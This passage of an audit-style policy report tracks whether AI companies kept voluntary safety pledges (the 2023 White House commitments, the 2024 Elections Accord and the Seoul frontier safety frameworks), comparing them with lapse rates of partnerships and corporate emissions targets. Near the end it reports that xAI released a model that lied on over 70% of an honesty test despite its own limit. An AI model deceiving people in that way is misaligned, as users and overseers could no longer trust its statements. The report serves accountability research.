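Most of the partnerships seem to have had few resources. Pattberg and Widerberg found signs of staff at 30% of them, office space at 23% and a budget plan at 15%. About 65% told the UN that they were still looking for money. *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally*, Hale and Mauzerall's early check on the finances, found that most of the funding came from governments and less than 1% from the private sector. Total funding rose more than fourfold, from under 250 million dollars at the end of the summit to 1.02 billion by 2004, but Chan, citing Hale and Mauzerall, attributes this mainly to large existing programmes being relabelled as partnerships.

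If every partnership had started work and then stopped at a steady rate, losing 38% in five to six years would mean an annual rate of 8% to 9%. Counting all 211 as lapsed raises the rate to between 16% and 18%. But many of the partnerships probably never started, so it is more accurate to say that over a third failed at launch and that nobody knows how quickly the others stopped. The UN register is weak evidence about the later years. It had shrunk from over 340 entries to 196 by 2015, which is about 6% a year if it peaked around 2006. Some partnerships may have left the register because they had finished their work, though, and new entries may hide some departures.

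The average also conceals some successes. Pattberg and Widerberg describe the GAVI Alliance, which widens access to vaccines, as highly effective.

### Emissions targets that vanished

Companies' climate targets ought to be easy to audit because they have a number and a deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported their targets to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses, in fiscal years 2010 to 2021. The study included only targets that covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys, and that ran for more than three years from the base year.

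They separated two kinds of failure. A target failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had not met it. It disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without having met it. A company might, for example, announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and never mention it again. The results were:

- 633 companies (60.8%) achieved their targets
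- 88 (8.5%) failed
- 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's target for that year was missing from its financial statements. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

Not every company whose target vanished had missed it. Jiang and colleagues took the companies that had promised an absolute cut, compared their vanished targets with the emissions they reported for 2020, and found that 63.2% would have missed them. If the same share holds for all 320, about 202 missed their targets. Adding the 88 companies that reported a failure gives about 290, or 28%, more than three times the share that reported one.

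The true number of vanished targets is probably higher than 320, because the sample excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. A company with several targets also counts as having achieved them if it met one and another disappeared. The pandemic doesn't explain much of the total, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances, so an auditor who relied on news coverage would have missed nearly all of them. All three companies in the news had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers also found no significant penalty for failure in share prices, environmental ratings or media sentiment, although ratings and sentiment had improved when companies announced the targets. Shares in two of the three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did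 fall by about 4% and 6% relative to expectations, but two cases can't establish much.

Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that require environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public. Another possible explanation is that companies elsewhere claimed success on weaker evidence.

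The annual rate depends on how long the targets ran, and the paper gives only a three-year minimum. If they typically ran for five to ten years, losing 39% of them works out to 5% to 9% a year. Counting only the estimated 28% that were actually missed gives 3% to 6%. A constant rate fits poorly anyway, because open failures all happen at the deadline, while disappearances happen at any time before it.

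### Why the rates differ

| Group | What counts as a lapse | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 trade organisations | Zombie or dead in a given year | None can be calculated from the shares |
| 561 intergovernmental organisations, first ten years | End by any route | 0.9% |
| Intergovernmental organisations in the 1990s | End by any route | 2.0% |
| About 330 Johannesburg partnerships | Little or no output after five to six years | 8–9% |
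| About 330 Johannesburg partnerships | No output, or output unrelated to goals | 16–18% |
| 1,041 companies with 2020 emissions targets | Missed or vanished | 5–9%, if targets ran for five to ten years |

Some of the gap between treaty bodies and partnerships is real. Member states have to negotiate a treaty, rent an office and hire staff before an organisation enters the count, and closing the organisation usually takes another joint decision. A Johannesburg partnership could enter the register with no staff or money. So weak treaty projects probably dropped out before a body was founded, and weak partnerships after they were announced.

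The rest of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. A treaty body is alive in the count of 561 even if it meets only once every few years and achieves nothing. A partnership that behaved the same way could easily have failed the output test. In Gray's figures, trade organisations were dead in only 10% of years, but either dead or zombies in 48%. An output test would surely raise the lapse rate of the 561 organisations, perhaps to several times 0.9%.

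Emissions targets differ from both because they have an end date. By 2020, a company must have met its target, missed it or stopped talking about it, so the target can't remain a zombie for decades. Companies can also stop talking about a target without anyone's permission, which helps explain why disappearances outnumbered open failures by more than three to one.

### How far AI initiatives resemble these groups

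Company pledges on AI safety most resemble the emissions targets. Both are voluntary, companies report on themselves, and an announcement brings immediate good publicity. But many AI pledges have no deadline or number, so companies can claim for longer that they are keeping them. A tonne of carbon dioxide also meant the same thing in 2020 as in 2010, whereas a pledge about a company's most powerful models covers different systems every few months, which gives companies more reasons, some of them good, to rewrite it. The 5% to 9% range is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for missed or abandoned AI pledges, but it may be too low once weakened ones count as well.

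Networks, funds and observatories look more like the Johannesburg partnerships, because their founders can announce them without a treaty. Over a third of those partnerships failed to launch. That is the most useful figure to apply to new initiatives, and an auditor can often tell within a year or two whether one has launched. An initiative that opens with a named director and money in the bank should do better than the average partnership, since most of the partnerships showed no sign of having staff.

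The AI safety institutes are the hardest to match with the bodies in these studies. They do technical work, which helped treaty bodies survive, but each belongs to a single government, which can close or redirect it without negotiating with other governments. The 0.9% rate is therefore probably too low for them. National agencies would be a better comparison, but none of the studies followed them.

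AI initiatives are also young and few in number. Treaty bodies ended more often in their second decade than in their first, so three years of survival is weak evidence of how long an institute will last. Among a dozen initiatives followed for three years, an auditor would expect 0.3 lapses at an annual rate of 0.9%, about three at 9%, and about five at 17%. Three lapses and five are hard to tell apart in so small a group, but either number would be enough to show that AI initiatives do not last as long as treaty bodies.

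## The 2023 White House commitments

The safety pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have no fixed end date, unlike the corporate emissions targets. The companies said they would keep the pledges until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments:

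1. To red-team their models (attack them to find flaws) with both their own staff and outside experts
2. To share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. To protect unreleased model weights from theft and from insiders
4. To reward outsiders who report flaws
5. To mark AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. To report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
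7. To prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. To build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change

Some of the commitments hardly applied to some signatories. Palantir, for instance, promised to protect model weights, although Wang and colleagues do not believe it develops frontier models.

The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" but assigned nobody to monitor them. Journalists made the first checks a year later. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkilä found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published that July by the AI news outlet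 Transformer, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies technically met most commitments, but often in a weak form.

### From eight promises to 480 verdicts

The most complete check is the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which used company documents published by 31 December 2024 to score 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 verdicts. Two coders each had to justify every verdict with a source and a quotation.

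Each company's score on indicators about a particular model was based on one flagship product, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Phi-4 is a small model that probably fell outside the July 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

The criteria were often demanding. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to distinguish it from external red-teaming and show that it covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal exercises but scored 0 because it had not said what they covered. Adobe and Apple lost the point for the same reason.

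### The results

On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 of 30 (13.3%).

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
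| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The overall average depends on how the team divided the text of the commitments into indicators. Seven of the 30 indicators come from the commitment on public reporting, and only two from the one on rewards for reporting flaws. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49%.

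Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

The July signatories' lead and the Forum members' lead are largely the same pattern, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so there is little sign that signing early mattered in itself. The Forum's members are mostly the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents, and that alone might explain their lead.

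Membership in the Forum also raised scores directly. Because of it, the coders credited all six members with sharing information with other companies and with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, so most of the gap remains.

### How far the coders agreed

Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% agreement between their two coders substantial, but that figure includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

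kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder said yes. If both said yes about as often as the final scores do, in 53.3% of cases, they would both say yes by chance in 0.533² of cases and both say no in 0.467²:

chance agreement = 0.284 + 0.218 = 0.502

kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

Under a common rule of thumb, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and only those above 0.60 are substantial. The coders may have said yes at rates different from the final ones, but kappa would stay close to 0.5 unless one or both had said yes or no far more often.

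The coders disagreed on 117 verdicts, about seven for each company. If the team had settled these by coin toss instead of discussion, a company's score would typically have moved by four or five points. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single indicator, or 3.3 points, so it means very little. The 34-point gap between the Forum's members and the other companies is far too large to come from disputed verdicts.

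### Points for promises that did not apply

The eight companies that made no audio or image models received a total of 32 automatic points for marking AI-generated content. Amazon received another automatic point because its flagship Nova models produce no audio. Of the eight companies that made audio or image models, six earned full marks, Stability AI scored 75%, and Apple scored 0%.

Automatic points also explain why Wang and colleagues give two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Five companies earned points by publishing evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI satisfied two of the three indicators each, and Amazon and Google satisfied one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%. The detailed score sheet also gives Palantir all three points, on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the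 total to 11 points, or 22.9%.

The lower figure is better to quote because it fits the same abstract's statement that 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero. For the same reason, Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text but 47% in the score sheet. The overall average of 53.3% includes Palantir's three automatic points.

Of the 256 points, 36 were automatic. Leaving these out as "not applicable" lowers the average from 53.3% to 49.5% and Inflection's score from 37% to 27%. It also widens the gap between the Forum's members and the other companies to 40 percentage points, because nearly all of the automatic points went to companies outside the Forum. If the coders agreed on all 36, which seems likely, kappa for the remaining verdicts is about 0.47.

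The scoring was too harsh on one promise. The companies promised to set up rewards for reporting flaws *or* to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. The team made each half a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each lost a point this way. Under the original wording, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, which makes the average score 50% rather than 34%.

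Coders can disagree about what a bounty programme has to include. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI the point for covering model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI document.

### Points that depend on another body

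All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have earned the point anyway, but the coders cited only the consortium for the other ten. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with governments, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

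Twelve points therefore depended on a government body that the companies did not control. If the government closed the consortium and ended both agreements, the average would fall from 53.3% to 50.8% without any company changing its conduct. An auditor repeating the study might easily record that fall as decay.

The government renamed the institute in 2025, which matters to anyone repeating the study. Anthropic would probably keep its point, because its page on voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026) still names the institute's successor among the bodies it works with on independent testing. The simplest safeguard is to record which points depend on membership of another body and to report the score with and without them.

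### Disclosure and conduct

A company could have kept most of its promises in private and still scored close to zero, because only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything. Inflection, which scored 0% on model-weight security, may be an example. Inflection (2025) told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypted its weights and let only vetted staff handle them. It sent that reply on 16 January 2025, just after the cut-off, and included no supporting evidence, so the coders could not have verified it even if they had seen it.

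Relying on company documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming based on its report on o1. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party for an earlier model, GPT-4o, before knowing whether the model was safe. The coders could not use this evidence because it came from the press and concerned a different model.

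Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have done more than it disclosed, but give three reasons for scoring disclosure. The commitments were public and prominent, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Scoring disclosure is also fair in that each company controls its own score. Finally, companies could probably publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

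These are good reasons to criticise a company for silence, but most of the zero scores for model-weight security still count as "undetermined" on the status scale used here.

The objection doesn't apply to the sixth commitment, which was a promise to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations covering severe risks such as help with biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Another five, including Microsoft and IBM, published milder safety tests, and a more lenient coder would have given them the evaluation point. Only Anthropic satisfied all seven indicators, so by the end of 2024 it had delivered on public reporting and the other 15 had partly delivered, which is the most solid result in the study.

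### After the change of administration

The scores stop three weeks before Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president on 20 January 2025. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the voluntary commitments alone, since they were the companies' own promises. The companies' later conduct is much less well documented.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked signatories for written updates. Google and Inflection answered commitment by commitment a few days before the inauguration. Amazon (2025) replied on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, that it continued to invest in AI safety "in line with those commitments". It described its red-teaming, its work with industry groups and its watermarks, but gave no details of how it protected its own model weights.

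People of Color in Tech, citing a watchdog group called The Midas Project, reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website (*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them.

An archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page lists the White House pledge fourth of eight, but the copy is hard to date. Anthropic (2024) gives 19 November 2024 as the date of the last update, but the text describes the Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, so at least part of it must be later. Either Anthropic made this copy shortly before the deletion, or it restored the entry afterwards. An auditor who trusted the printed date would miss the second possibility.

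Under the rules used here, the deletion is not a lapse, because Clark said the company still intended to keep the promise, but it made the commitment harder to follow. Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for matching its commitments to its actions. The archived copy does this for the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments but not for the 2023 White House pledge, so it is difficult to say which practice would have to stop for the pledge to lapse.

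### A parallel check of the election accord

The Brennan Center's published analysis covers a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord. Companies announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, a year when many countries voted. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 signatories that day, and the number later reached 27. According to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, the accord concerned AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or officials say and do, or that mislead people about how to vote. Its eight commitments included detecting such content, educating the public and being transparent about company policies.

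Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used a different method from the White House study. Instead of searching for documents, the analysts looked at three occasions on which companies could report:

- a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, which 85% of the companies answered
- a progress update on the accord's website in September 2024, to which fewer than half contributed
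- the Brennan Center's own request in December 2024, which 12 of the 27 answered

Six companies took part in all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three occasions. This figure measures how many subjects a company wrote about, so it isn't comparable with the 53.3% from the White House study. The social network X, for example, said its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measures.

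The ratings could also change with the length of an answer. In its reply to Warner, Google described 25 million euros for media literacy and information panels for voters, and the analysts rated its public education commitment as met. In the accord's progress update, Google mentioned the same kind of work in one general sentence, and they rated the commitment as partly met. The Brennan Center then kept each company's best rating from the three occasions. This favors companies that wrote one good letter and hides any decline between May and December, so the combined ratings can't be used to calculate a decay rate.

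Asking companies directly can reveal unpublished practices that a search of their websites would miss. The response rate is also informative, because the signatories had promised transparency and more than half of them did not answer a direct question about their progress within a year of signing.

The accord covered only the 2024 elections, so its commitments have expired, though companies may have kept following them. Just Security, a website on law and policy, argued in early 2025 that companies should use the end of the accord to create something more lasting. In June 2026, before the US midterm elections, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) still asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

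### Audit entry

| | White House commitments | AI Elections Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2023 (7 companies), September 2023 (8), July 2024 (Apple) | 16 February 2024 |
| Promised | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust, until regulation takes over | Eight commitments on deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections |
| Staff | No monitoring body | No monitoring body |
| Money | No sum named | No sum named |
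| Outputs | Public evidence or automatic credit for 256 of 480 verdicts by 31 December 2024 | Self-reports that addressed 66.4% of commitments on average |
| Status | Public reporting: delivered by Anthropic, partly delivered by the other 15. Other commitments: mostly undetermined | Undetermined, since nobody verified the companies' claims. Expired after 2024 |
| Lapse | No date, because the promises had no deadline | None recorded |

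## The 2024 Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to audit than the White House pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons.

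### What the companies agreed

Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

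Under the text that AGORA archived, each company agreed to:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached one
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds

Two clauses loosen these promises. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The text also covers only "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders could argue that the commitments don't apply to its models.

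### How many published

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the standard list of published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025 and still counted twelve after METR updated it that December. METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the same promise, covers the other eight signatories.

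| What the signatory published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something different | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR seems to have become more critical of IBM's and Samsung's documents. In a March 2025 footnote, it called them "similar" to the twelve. On the web page, it describes IBM's as a summary of existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's as a framework for on-device AI. An auditor who accepted both would count 14 of 20 companies as having published frameworks.

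The twelve also include xAI, which is a doubtful case. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, describes xAI's February 2025 draft as largely placeholders. xAI published a fuller version that August, six months late, so only eleven signatories had a finished framework in March.

Eight of the 20 signatories (40%) published no framework, close to the 38% of Johannesburg partnerships that produced little or nothing. These eight never met the commitment, so the 40% is not a yearly failure rate.

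The best figure for December 2026 is 12 of 20 companies, as the count has probably changed little since December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. It doesn't cover the other four companies in the bottom row of the table, so METR's list is the latest evidence for them. If all four have published since, the total would be 16, but nothing suggests that any of them has.

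### The grades at the deadline

The Midas Project, the watchdog that reported Anthropic's deletion of the White House pledge, ran a Seoul Commitment Tracker with a deadline of 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. It graded the original sixteen signatories on the quality of their written policies and, where there was evidence, on how well they carried them out. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies received an F.

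According to the tracker, ten companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. At least four of the ten must have published a framework, because only six of the original signatories are missing from METR's list of frameworks. The most common fault was vague and incomplete thresholds, which the Midas Project found at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

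Some frameworks also had escape clauses. Google warned in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and Meta limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". The Seoul text contains neither exception. Whether a framework with such a clause keeps the promise is a matter of judgement, and the letter grades reflect one watchdog's view. The finding that ten of 16 fell short is more useful to an auditor than the grades, because others could repeat the check component by component.

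### What the twelve documents contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and grouped them under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks.

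A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

METR's December 2025 update lists which frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which give conditions for halting deployment, and which give conditions for halting development. Those three elements come closest to the core of the Seoul commitments.

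| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
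| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The two checks agree quite well. The six frameworks with all three elements have the six highest scores, although Microsoft ties with Amazon.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by combining the highest score any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already written. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, at 75% and 20%. The 54% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion favors scores that the coders mistakenly set too high.

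The scoring has other weaknesses. One researcher made the first judgement on each criterion, and others reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained, so there is no agreement rate like the one in the White House study. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and leaving G42 out would not change the median. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 verdicts, so readers can check G42's score.

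Company rankings depend on what the scorers count. Meta ranks narrowly above Google in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework is more explicit about how threats might unfold. Google ranks well ahead on other scorecards, which also count safety research and test reports.

### Why 12 of 20 and 18% can both be true

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, and a typical framework scored 18% on Stelling and colleagues' demanding benchmark of good practice. They call the benchmark aspirational, and much of it goes beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. On governance, the companies committed in Seoul only to assigning roles and providing sufficient resources. A framework can therefore cover the main points of the Seoul text and still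 score badly. The six frameworks with all three of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34%.

Some of the low scores, however, do show companies falling short of the Seoul commitments, which require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that no company reached 25% on defining its limits of acceptable risk. Companies often described these limits with words such as "severe", without any measurable condition, so an outsider can't check whether a model has exceeded them.

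The 18% median also excludes the eight signatories without a framework. If each of them scored zero, the median for all 20 would be between 10% and 11%, and the average would drop from 19% to 11%. Zero is a harsh assumption for IBM and Samsung, whose documents SaferAI did not score.

Neither figure measures compliance with the Seoul promise. The closest measure is the share of signatories whose frameworks had all three of METR's elements, which was six of 20, or 30%, in December 2025. It is only approximate because the Seoul text let companies define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. Cohere, Naver or Nvidia might therefore deserve some credit not reflected in the table. Several of the six have also weakened their conditions for halting since then.

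All of these figures concern documents. The promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds is much harder to check, because most thresholds are vague and companies run their own tests. xAI is an unusually clear case because it was the only one of the twelve publishers to set a simple numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That looks like a breach, since Gallagher describes the limit as covering any model. A breach like this wouldn't show up in the SaferAI score, which is based on what a framework promises.

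### The companies that published nothing

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. It adds that the problem isn't specific to China. By METR's count, five of the 17 other signatories also failed to publish one. Three companies are too few to support any conclusion about China, particularly as MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the deadline, although by December 2025 those two had had ten months to publish a framework.

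Chinese companies may feel that their domestic commitments serve the same purpose as Seoul's. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language similar to Seoul's, with promises to red-team models and to be open about their capabilities and limits. The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote are about testing and fixing problems, and a company could honour them without publishing any thresholds. A survey of 13 Chinese developers by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found that only three had published results of risk evaluations.

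In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which never signed the Seoul commitments, and Concordia AI released a public safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul. Intended as a model for developers in China, it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the framework as a sign that practice in China is moving closer to practice elsewhere, but notes that the country's Seoul signatories had not kept their promise.

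Z.ai's case suggests that a company may care about AI safety without publishing a safety framework. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, while no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Z.ai also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, though the institute's reviewers criticised the company for leaving safety to government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

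The most convenient excuse for a smaller developer is that it doesn't build frontier models. Under the definition in the Seoul text, if a company's best model is well behind the leaders, the promise to limit the risks of frontier models covers none of its models. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute could plausibly argue this, and perhaps 01.AI could too.

The argument about scope is weak for two reasons. The companies knew the definition when they signed, and they accepted the publicity that came with signing. A framework is also meant to be written before a company has a dangerous model. Magic wrote its policy around tests that it promised to develop before deploying frontier coding models, and METR has drafted a template for companies that have not reached the frontier. The argument is weaker still for Mistral, which has signed the European Union's safety rules for developers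 of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Mistral's leaders played down the risks. A fair auditor would record these companies as "not delivered" and note their argument beside the verdict.

### Whether laws produced later frameworks

All twelve frameworks, counting xAI's draft, existed by March 2025, before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September. These rules could have prompted the frameworks only if companies were already preparing for them. No signatory is known to have published its first framework because a law required it.

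The laws probably affected companies that had already published. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's overdue framework is the most likely case of a company delivering late because of legal pressure. It appeared in August 2025, when the EU's obligations began, and xAI had signed the code's chapter on safety and security. But xAI had also publicly missed its own deadline, and the timing alone doesn't show which of the two prompted it to publish.

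METR (2026) sets out whom these laws cover:

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must do with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish it and follow it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, from August 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Signatories of the code send it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary only if needed to manage the risk |

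The revenue limit in California probably excludes most of the signatories that published nothing. In Europe, Mistral could have sent the AI Office a complete framework privately, which would comply with the code but break its Seoul promise to publish one. New York's law, which is similar to California's, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require frameworks from January 2028, along with a yearly independent audit of whether each company followed its own.

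California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks but also to put less in them. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. TensorFeed, a little-known AI news site, lists a similar OpenAI document from May 2026.

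These two are the clearest examples of frameworks written because of a law, and both came from companies that had already kept the promise to publish. Gallagher concludes that rules that companies write for themselves will drift towards the weakest version. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that the law's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best methods.

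An early dispute shows that the law may be hard to enforce. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February 2026 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

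### Audit entry

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|
| Announced | 21 May 2024 (16 signatories), 7 February 2025 (four more) |
| Promised | To publish a safety framework with risk thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below them |
| Staff | No monitoring body |
| Money | No sum named |
| Outputs | Twelve frameworks, one of them only a draft until August 2025, and two documents of a different kind |
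| Status | Publication: delivered by 11, partly delivered by IBM, Samsung and xAI, not delivered by six. Holding back dangerous models: mostly undetermined |
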